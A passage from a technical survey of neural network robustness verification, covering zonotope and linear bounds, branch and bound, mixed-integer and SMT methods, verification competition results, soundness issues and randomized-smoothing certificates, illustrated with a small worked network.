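A zonotope represents a set of values by a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1. For the L-infinity property, x1 = 1 + 0.3β1 and x2 = 1 + 0.3β2. A weighted sum only changes the centre and the vectors, so x1 - x2 becomes 0.3β1 - 0.3β2. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier scales the expression and adds a new factor for the error. The second ReLU's output becomes 0.5(x1 - x2) + 0.15 + 0.15β3, which covers the strip between Neurify's two parallel lines. The margin is then 0.85 + 0.15β1 + 0.45β2 - 0.15β3. Its lowest value is 0.85 - 0.75 = 0.1, the same as the linear bound. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. The input and the output are shadows of the same cube, so their shared factors preserve the dependence between input and output that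 interval arithmetic loses.

A star set adds linear constraints on the factors. For example, the L1 property becomes x1 = 1 + 0.6β1 and x2 = 1 + 0.6β2 with |β1| + |β2| ≤ 1, which describes the diamond exactly. At an unstable ReLU, a star set can keep all three sides of the triangle, while a zonotope uses the wider strip. Koller and colleagues use a closely related form, the constrained zonotope. The extra precision makes computation slower. A zonotope's lowest value in any direction is a simple sum, but finding it for a star set with general constraints requires solving a linear program for each direction.

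### Why bounds loosen with radius and depth

The error at a single ReLU grows with the radius. If its input is v at the reference point and can move by r in either direction, then l = v - r and u = v + r, and the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is

(r² - v²)/(2r) whenever r exceeds |v|.

Below that threshold the ReLU is stable and the gap is zero. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) uses this expression for L-infinity perturbations, where r is the radius times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. With v = 1, the gap is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2 and about 1.9 at r = 4. A larger radius also makes more ReLUs unstable.

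In the worked network, for an L-infinity radius ε of up to 0.5, the true minimum is 1 - 2ε, the linear bound is 1 - 3ε and the interval bound is 1 - 4ε. The network is robust at every radius below 0.5, but linear bounds can prove this only below 1/3 and interval bounds only below 1/4.

Wang and colleagues found that linear bounds alone decided far fewer images as the radius grew on a convolutional MNIST network, whose first layers apply the same small set of weights across the image. The bounds left 2 of 100 images undecided at a radius of 2 grey levels, 18 at 4, 58 at 5 and all 100 at 10. Most of the 58 undecided at radius 5 were robust, since Neurify's full procedure, which also splits unstable ReLUs, proved 86 of the 100 images robust at that radius.

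The overestimate grows with depth because interval arithmetic computes each layer's ranges from the previous layer's ranges. Suppose each layer replaces a pair of values (p, q) with (p + q, p - q), plus constants large enough to keep every ReLU on. Ignoring the constants, two such layers turn (p, q) into (2p, 2q), so the true width doubles every two layers. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at every layer, so after ten layers its ranges are 32 times too wide.

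Linear bounds are exact in that example because the terms cancel. But once a network has unstable ReLUs, later weights multiply the errors, and the wider ranges make more later ReLUs look unstable. Wang and colleagues state that the final error is exponential in the error at each unit. The appendix they cite proves only a maximum error for a single unit, so it is safer to read the claim as a description of how errors compound than as a measured rate.

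### Tightening the bounds

The triangle is the best relaxation of one ReLU given only the range of its input. A verifier can do better by using more information. In the worked network's L-infinity property, x2 is at least 0.7, so ReLU(x1 - x2) is at most x1 - 0.7. This gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2 - 1) - (x1 - 0.7) = x2 - 0.3 ≥ 0.4,

which is exactly the true minimum. The triangle missed it because it used the range of x1 - x2 and not the separate ranges of x1 and x2. For a ReLU with many inputs, the number of inequalities of this kind grows exponentially, so a verifier has to choose a few.

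Multi-neuron methods instead relate the outputs of several ReLUs to one another. The extra computation doesn't always verify many more images. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, tested three older tools on a small CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. At an L-infinity radius of 0.0024, DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, verified 1% of images. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, verified 25%, and PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, verified 26%. On a larger network, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images and DeepPoly took three days. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival method, and max-pooling is unusually hard for all three tools. The long running times help explain the interest in selective versions such as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

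Other recent work shrinks the input region. In the worked network at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, x1 and x2 lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The linear bound is now m ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 - 1.4, which falls to -0.2, so the first attempt fails. But a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, so it must satisfy 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 ≤ 1.4. Since both inputs are at least 0.6, any counterexample must lie in a much smaller box, where x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at most about 0.73.

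The verifier then computes new bounds for the smaller box, where x1 - x2 ranges only from about -0.13 to 0.4. The new upper line gives m ≥ 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 - 1.1. The minimum of this bound over the box is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.6). The smaller box therefore contains no counterexample, so the original one doesn't either.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints in this way to cut down the input region and tighten the ranges of hidden units. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes, whose shared factors turn a condition on the output directly into one on the input. When an attempt gives neither a proof nor a counterexample, their algorithm splits the input set and shrinks it using such conditions before trying again. They report results competitive with the top-ranked tools on benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition.

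## Deciding the cases that bounds leave open

When the lower bound on the margin is negative and no attack has found a counterexample, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases and computes a new bound for each. This situation arises in the worked network at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, where x1 and x2 lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The linear bound is -0.2, although the true minimum is 0.2. Shrinking the box, as described earlier, also settles this property, but splitting takes less arithmetic.

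The only unstable ReLU receives x1 - x2, so there are two cases:

- If x1 ≤ x2, the ReLU outputs 0. The margin is x1 + x2 - 1, which is at least 0.2.
- If x1 ≥ x2, the ReLU outputs x1 - x2. The margin is 2x2 - 1, which is also at least 0.2.

Every point in the box falls into at least one case, so the property holds.

### Branch and bound on ReLUs

With many unstable ReLUs, one split is rarely enough. Branch and bound keeps a list of undecided pieces, which starts with the whole problem, and repeats these steps:

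1. Take a piece from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the piece.
3. Otherwise, run the network at the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, report a counterexample.
4. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and add two pieces to the list, one where its input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero.

The property is proved once no pieces remain on the list. In a piece with no unstable ReLUs, the margin is a linear function, so a linear programming solver can find its exact minimum. The search therefore always ends, and the method is complete.

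The order of the splits affects how long verification takes. Neurify uses gradients to estimate which relaxed ReLUs affect the output most, splits those first, and passes the constraints to a linear solver. Beta-CROWN avoids the solver by building each split into the linear bound.

Suppose a verifier needs the minimum of 2x1 - x2 in the half of the box where x1 ≥ x2. If it ignores the split, it gets 1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2, at a point outside that half. But x1 - x2 is never negative in that half, so subtracting β(x1 - x2), for any β ≥ 0, can't raise the function there. With β = 1, the function becomes x1, and its minimum, 0.6, is the exact answer. Beta-CROWN gives each split its own β and tunes them all by gradient steps, as alpha-CROWN does with its slopes. Any non-negative values give a valid bound, and a graphics processor can work on many pieces at once.

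An L1 limit changes only the last step, where the verifier uses the norm, because the splits apply to hidden units and do not change the set of inputs. The network in the worked example needs no split at an L1 radius of 0.4, because the linear bound already equals the true minimum of 0.2.

### Mixed-integer programming

Integer programming, which Kim and Luedtke applied to binarized networks, also works for ReLU networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote each unstable ReLU exactly, using linear constraints and one variable that must be 0 or 1. For an input y between l and u and an output z, the constraints are

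z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y - l(1 - a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second then requires y ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal y, and the first requires y ≥ 0. Stable ReLUs don't need the variable a.

The solver starts by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the triangle from the previous section. In the worked network l = -0.8 and u = 0.8, so at y = 0 the solver can set a = 0.5 and z = 0.4, although the ReLU's true output is 0. This error makes the first bound -0.2. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which are the two cases above. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN combines this formulation with the tighter ranges from alpha-CROWN, according to its developers in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

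An L1 limit needs only the helper variables introduced earlier, one per input. Tjeng and colleagues also minimised the size of the perturbation, so that one run finds the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For the worked network, this perturbation has size 0.5 in both the L1 and L-infinity norms and moves the input to (1, 0.5), where the margin is zero.

### SMT search

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search over cases with a specialised method for each kind of constraint. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, uses this approach to decide whether a counterexample exists. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as unrelated variables and satisfies the remaining constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs one at a time, and splits a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail.

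On the worked network, the search might begin at x1 = x2 = 0.6. The first ReLU then outputs 0.2, so a counterexample needs the second to output at least 0.2, but its input is 0. Raising x1 to 0.8 brings that input up to 0.2, but it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.4, so the second must now output at least 0.4. Each such repair leaves the same gap of 0.2. After a set number of attempts, Reluplex splits the second ReLU into two cases, and the simplex method finds that neither has a solution.

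Reluplex splits a ReLU only when it must, so it may never split many of them. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, combines linear bounds with a technique from logic solvers for learning from failed branches. If the search finds that two ReLUs can't both be on, it records this and never tries that combination again.

In Reluplex and its successor Marabou, an L1 limit adds a group of linear constraints, with the same helper variables, that the simplex method must satisfy.

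### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can instead cut the range of an input in half. This narrows the ranges of many hidden units at once, but the proof may need more pieces. For the example network at radius 0.4, three cuts divide the input region into four boxes, and the linear bounds prove the property on each box.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.07 |
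| 0.6 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.13 |

Halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and 2^784 for a 784-pixel digit image. Each split also tightens the bounds less when there are many inputs. If a hidden unit weights all its inputs equally, halving one input's range narrows the unit's range by 10% with five inputs, but by only 0.06% with 784. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

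Input splitting suits L-infinity because each half of a box is also a box. Splitting an L1 ball produces pieces that aren't L1 balls, so the verifier has to track which part of each box lies inside the original ball. Reaching a box away from the centre uses up some of the radius. For example, if the centre is (1, 1), the box with x1 from 0.4 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6 is at least 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 away, so a verifier can discard it when the L1 radius is 0.6. For a closer box, it can allocate the remaining radius to the inputs with the largest absolute weights, as in the greedy procedure described earlier.

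### Why the cost can explode

A problem with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of cases. With 50 unstable ReLUs, a program that handled a million combinations per second would need about 36 years to check them all. Searches are usually far shorter because one positive bound on a piece eliminates every combination inside it, but the worst case is still exponential in k.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark for the competition shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logic formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network also checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. An expression such as ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1) can do this because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that settled every such network quickly would also solve the logic problem quickly, which nobody knows how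 to do.

The work needed to decide these cases also depends on how a network computes its function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For instance, a designer could replace an always-positive value y with t + ReLU(y - t) - ReLU(t - y), which equals y but has two unstable ReLUs if y can fall on either side of t.

Complete verification of image classifiers still runs into this limit. In a benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Kaulen reports running alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks trained to be easier to certify, with up to 1,000 seconds per property. The program ran out of time on 2,994 properties (5%), and on 14% of those for the worst network.

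### The state of the tools in 2026

The 2026 verification competition had thirteen tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 properties. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the timeouts for most benchmarks added up to no more than six hours. They rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which made the maximum total 2,400. The 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks and a maximum of 1,600, so the table also gives each score as a share of the maximum.

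| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score | Properties settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1566.9 (98%) | 2344.0 (98%) | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2278.6 (95%) | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (77%) | 1813.6 (76%) | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (89%) | 1725.5 (72%) | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 665.3 (28%) | 1,551 |

In both years, the organisers' main technical conclusion was that the best tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors and use branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had Claude Code, an AI coding program, write it over two months. It had no incorrect results in the main track. Several organisers, including Bak, entered their own tools, but the result files and scoring scripts are public.

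Comparing SuperSimple with alpha-beta-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. Kaulen built SuperSimple as a baseline that runs PGD and then computes CROWN and alpha-CROWN bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. A simple attack can therefore find most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, but most proofs need more than one round of bounds. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmark designers had removed properties that CROWN could prove.

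NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth partly because of penalties for incorrect answers. On a sentence-classification benchmark, it gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones. Each error lost it 150 points, so its total for the benchmark was negative, and the organisers counted it as zero.

Tools can also gain points in the ranking from doubtful proofs. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warned that this version might not expose unsound tools. No other tool contradicted ACT, so it scored 100 and alpha-beta-CROWN scored 61.5. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN finished 56 points short of a perfect total score, and it lost 38.5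 of those points on this benchmark.

### How a verdict can be wrong

Some wrong verdicts come from rounding. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000 equals 0 if the machine works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors add a layer's products in different orders, so a borderline counterexample can work on one machine and fail on another.

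In 2025, some counterexamples failed when the competition organisers replayed them on different hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of scores, one strict and one that accepts counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001. The verifier NNV had no incorrect results under strict scoring but 19 with the tolerance, all on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

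The strict figures contradict each other, however. That benchmark had 200 properties, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* credits NNV with 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so the two tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 properties. The tolerance changed whether a counterexample could count against a rival's proof, but it was too small to change the networks or the properties much.

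NNV's entry also included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain some of these errors. SobolBox is a clearer case because it relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "property holds" answers as unsound. Its count of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 with the tolerance.

The stricter input check of 2026 didn't remove every contradiction. In a benchmark of 50 cruise-control properties, alpha-beta-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property must have been counted as both proved and disproved. The 0.0001 tolerance on outputs allows this.

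Software bugs are harder to detect, because a false proof leaves no input to replay. *SoundnessBench* (2024) looks for them using networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct answers almost everywhere else nearby, so that attacks would miss the errors. A tool that claims to prove such a network correct throughout the region around one of these points must be wrong. With 206 of these hidden counterexamples, *SoundnessBench* found bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

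The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a version of this benchmark for the competition. In 2025 all 50 of its properties had counterexamples, and alpha-beta-CROWN found one for each. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18, and both tools earned points for these answers under strict scoring. With the tolerance, their totals of incorrect results across the main track rose by 12 and 18 respectively. Designing the benchmark may have helped the winning team's own tool, but the other tools' proofs were still wrong.

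The 2026 version had 60 properties. Five tools each proved 14, so this version apparently mixes true properties with false ones. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and made no errors. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and received one penalty, and NeuralSAT received eight. The organisers penalised missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties, partly because of a bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

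Developers can catch some bugs by running sample inputs through the network and checking that each hidden value lies within its computed range. ACT includes such a check. A value outside its range reveals an error, but passing the check on samples doesn't prove that the ranges are right for every input.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier writes a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Without a certificate, users usually have to trust the verifier or repeat its work with another tool.

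For the worked network at radius 0.4, the certificate would list the two cases and show that a counterexample is impossible in each:

- If x1 ≤ x2, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≤ 1. But adding x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.6 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2.
- If x1 ≥ x2, a counterexample needs 2x2 ≤ 1. But doubling x2 ≥ 0.6 gives 2x2 ≥ 1.2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the property, and that the listed multipliers produce the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker doesn't have to search for them, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

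An L1 limit fits the same format, since its helper variables only add linear inequalities. The certificate grows with the number of pieces, so a long search can produce a very large file. The certificate also covers only the property as written and the arithmetic that the checker assumes.

The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. They also plan to explore judging the tools' results against known answers where these exist.

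### What to record

An engineer should keep the exact network and property files, with a checksum for each, and record the verifier's version, settings, number format and hardware, so that someone else can check the verdict. The tool's name alone isn't enough, since alpha-beta-CROWN, for instance, has a main version and a separate one for reproducing its competition results.

The record of a counterexample should give every input value to at least nine significant digits, enough to recover a 32-bit floating-point number exactly. It should also give the margin and name the software that computed it. The 2026 organisers used ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 on a CPU. A margin of -0.2 should stay negative on another machine, but one of -0.0000001 may not.

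The record of a proof should include the certificate, if there is one. Otherwise it should include the splits and the lower bound for each resulting piece, so that another tool can recompute the bounds. It should also show whether the verifier allowed for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim that it does so on CPUs but make no such claim for GPUs.

A report of an undecided result should include the time limit, the best lower bound and the lowest margin that any attack found, so that someone with a faster tool can resume the search without repeating the work.

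## Certifying large networks with random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for the verifiers described so far. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the class the network predicts most often. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network, which is called the base classifier. The certificate depends only on how often the base classifier predicts the top class, so the method works on any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out.

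### Deriving an L1 radius

Suppose the noise shifts each input value independently by an amount drawn uniformly between -s and s. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2s, centred on the input. If an attacker perturbs the input by δ, the cube moves by δ, and most of it still overlaps the original cube.

A noisy copy of the original input lies outside the overlap only if, for some value i, it falls in a strip of width |δ_i| at the edge of the cube. This has probability |δ_i|/(2s) for each value, so the probability that it happens for at least one value is at most r/(2s), where r is the L1 size of the perturbation. Copies inside the overlap are equally likely for both inputs, and the network classifies each copy the same way whichever input it came from. The perturbation therefore changes the probability of any class by at most r/(2s).

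If the correct class has probability p, it keeps its majority as long as p - r/(2s) is greater than 1/2. The certified L1 radius is therefore

2s(p - 1/2).

With s = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8.

The network in the worked example is small enough to calculate p exactly. It outputs A wherever x2 > 0.5 and x1 + x2 > 1, so p is the fraction of the square around (1, 1) that lies in that region.

| s | Probability of A | Certified L1 radius |
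|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.719 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.22 |

The radius cannot exceed s, so too little noise limits the guarantee even when the vote is unanimous, while too much noise pushes copies into the region where the network outputs B. In this example, s = 0.5 is the best of the four settings, and its radius equals the smallest L1 change that makes the original network misclassify the input.

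### Sampling, confidence and abstention

For a real network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, followed a procedure that Cohen and colleagues had introduced for Gaussian noise:

1. Run the network on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 64, and note the most common class.
2. Run it on a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and count the votes for that class.
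3. Calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise, use the bound in place of p in the radius formula.

The second batch has to be fresh because a class may win the first one partly by luck, and reusing those votes would make the estimate of p too high. The usual lower bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, computed directly from the binomial distribution. For 90,000 votes out of 100,000 it is about 0.897, so with s = 1 the radius is 0.794 instead of 0.8. For 900 votes out of 1,000 the bound is about 0.867 and the radius about 0.73. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, as *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes.

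The calculation goes wrong if the system discards some noisy copies before the vote, for example because the network is unsure about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a system that discards nine out of ten copies. A class with 90% of the remaining votes then has only 9% of all the copies, and the share of discarded copies can change when the input moves. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the usual formula for Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives a valid radius, here exactly 0.1.

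### Laplace noise and uniform noise

Earlier L1 certificates used Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. If b is the scale of the noise, the radius is

-b ln(2(1 - p)).

We can compare the two kinds of noise fairly by giving them the same standard deviation. Uniform noise with s = 1 then corresponds to Laplace noise with b = 0.41. At p = 0.9, the uniform radius is 0.8 and the Laplace radius is 0.66. At p = 0.99, the Laplace radius is larger, at 1.60 compared with 0.98 for uniform, because the Laplace radius has no upper limit.

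The formulas alone therefore don't show which noise is better. Yang and colleagues proved that noise with cube-shaped level sets, such as uniform noise, gives the largest L1 radii for inputs whose predicted class barely wins the vote. In their tests, uniform noise also certified more images at every radius they reported. On ImageNet at an L1 radius of 4, certified accuracy was 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace noise. Stability training, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs differ between clean and noisy copies of an image, raised the uniform-noise figure to 39%.

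### Removing the sampling error

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced the added noise with random cuts. For each pixel value between 0 and 1, their method picks a cut point at random between 0 and 2s. If the cut falls between 0 and 1, it divides that range in two, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the cut falls above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5. (For s below 0.5, the method makes several evenly spaced cuts.)

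Two inputs differ after this step only if a cut falls between their values for some pixel. The probability of this is |δ_i|/(2s) for pixel i, so the probability that it happens for at least one pixel is again at most r/(2s). The L1 guarantee is therefore the same as for uniform noise.

The cuts for different pixels don't have to be independent, because the chances add up to the same limit however the cuts are related. Levine and Feizi therefore draw one random number and add a fixed offset for each pixel. Pixels in an image file have only 256 possible values, so the random number needs only 2s × 255 possible values. The program runs the network for each of these and gets the exact vote.

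The same shortcut, using one random number for every value, fails for added noise. Suppose a classifier answers A only if the first of two values exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same number to both values doesn't change their difference, so (0.8, 0.2) gets every vote for A and (0.6, 0.4) gets none. The L1 distance between these inputs is 0.4, so with s = 0.5 the share of votes for A should change by at most 0.4, but it changes by 1.

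An exact vote also makes it possible to certify a class that lacks a majority. The leading class can lose up to r/(2s) of the vote and the runner-up can gain as much, so the certified radius is s times the gap between their shares. If s = 1 and the top two classes have 45% and 25% of the votes, the radius is 0.2. The sampling procedure above would abstain, because it counts all the other votes as if they might go to one rival.

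The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without stability training. The Laplace figures come from Yang and colleagues and the others from Levine and Feizi, who reran the uniform-noise experiments.

| L1 radius | Laplace noise | Uniform noise | Deterministic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 71% | 72% |
| 1 | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 51% |
| 3 | 7% | 26% | 43% |
| 4 | 3% | 17% | 34% |

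Stability training raised the figures at radius 4 to 27% for uniform noise and 36% for deterministic cuts. The researchers chose the best noise level separately for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. The classifier that achieved 34% classified only 65% of unperturbed images correctly. A radius of 4 is also small compared with the 12 that Croce and Hein used for L1 attacks.

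For that classifier s was about 6, so roughly 92% of the cuts fell above 1 and replaced their pixel values with 0.5. A network can learn to ignore this fixed value. Uniform noise of the same strength destroys the same share of pixel values but scatters them between about -5 and 6, which makes them harder to ignore. Levine and Feizi attribute most of their gain at high noise levels to this difference, and most of the gain at middle levels to the exact vote.

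### Why L-infinity radii are so small

Gaussian noise is the standard choice for L2 perturbations. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, the radius is about 0.5 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977.

The corners of an L-infinity ball lie √d times its radius from the centre, where d is the number of input values, so dividing the L2 radius by √d gives a valid L-infinity radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.009, or about 2.3/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same L2 radius becomes 0.33/255, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file.

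Changing the type of noise can't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a base classifier that adds up all the input values and compares the sum with thresholds. Raising every value by ε raises the sum by εd, but independent noise spreads the sum by only σ√d because much of it cancels. The shift outweighs the noise once ε is well above σ/√d, so a certificate that must hold for every base classifier can't cover perturbations that large.

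### Three impossibility results from 2020

Kumar and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric and continuous, and that each value gets its own independent draw from the same distribution. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, no such noise can certify an L-infinity radius above

σ/√(2d(1 - p)).

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this limit is 2.6/255, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.5/255. A better distribution could not double this radius unless it also raised p. In the CIFAR-10 tests, p depended on the noise's standard deviation and hardly at all on its shape. Uniform noise, which works better for L1, has an even lower limit of 2s/d, or 0.17/255 for s = 1.

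Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, even one in which the noise on different pixels is related. They require it to guarantee an L-infinity radius ε for every base classifier whose top class leads the vote by more than a given amount, here called g. The average variance per pixel must then be at least

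ε²d(1 - g)/(800g²).

The variance has to grow with the number of pixels, but the pixel range stays fixed, so the noise hides the picture in large enough images. The factor of 800 makes the limit weak at ordinary image sizes. For ε = 8/255, a lead of 0.5 and pixels between 0 and 1, it requires a standard deviation of only 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet. Certifying with Gaussian noise would require 2.6 and 18. Blum and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constant, so their theorem shows how the noise must grow but doesn't rule out a useful certificate for CIFAR-10.

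Yang and colleagues go further by letting the noise distribution vary with the input. They assume two classes and a certificate that uses only the probability p. They also require that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gives clearly different votes under the noise. Under these conditions, when the winning class's probability is only moderately above one half, the L-infinity radius is at most a constant divided by √d. The L1 and L2 radii can't grow with the dimension d, but they don't have to shrink.

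These theorems limit only what smoothing can prove from the vote, not a network's actual robustness or what other verifiers can prove. A certificate could also use more information about the base classifier, though Yang and colleagues describe one such method as 100 times slower. They also leave open whether a method designed for many classes could do better. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space.

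Larger images can also tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels share much of their information. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions, the certified radii grew with resolution despite the division by √d. The benefit mostly disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, whose images are larger but also harder to classify. Progress since then has been limited, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the L-infinity radii from smoothing as inherently small.

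### What smoothing gives up compared with a solver's proof

Unlike a solver's proof, which covers the network itself, a smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. An engineer who certifies the vote and then deploys the base network alone has no guarantee. The base network may give a wrong answer in a small region inside the certified radius without changing the vote, because too few noisy copies land there. Smoothing also never produces a counterexample, so if the program abstains or certifies too small a radius, the property remains undecided.

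Sampled certificates can also be false. If each has a failure probability of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 would contain up to ten false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that greater confidence requires significantly more noisy copies. With the same number of copies, however, greater confidence often reduces the radius only slightly. For example, with 90,000 votes out of 100,000 and s = 1, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.794 to 0.791. Deterministic cuts remove this risk for L1, although the guarantee still covers only the vote.

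The large number of network evaluations is harder to avoid. Levine and Feizi measured 13.44 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for uniform noise with 100,000 noisy copies. Their own method took 0.41 seconds at the highest noise level, where it needs about 3,100 evaluations. The deployed system must also run the network many times for each prediction, which may be too slow for a controller that has to respond within milliseconds.

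## Image classifiers

Researchers who study perturbed images mostly use MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs and ImageNet's larger ones. They also tend to use the same few radii, which lets readers compare networks from different papers.

### The usual radii

With pixel values between 0 and 1, common choices are as follows.

| Dataset | Values per image | L-infinity radius | L1 radius |
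|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 or 2/255 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4, in work on random noise |

The L-infinity radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 became standard after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used them in 2017. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used 0.25 on MNIST. For L1, Tramèr and Boneh used a radius of 10 on MNIST, and Maini and colleagues used 12 on CIFAR-10. Researchers who want proofs often also use the smaller L-infinity radius of 2/255, because certified accuracy at 8/255 is low.

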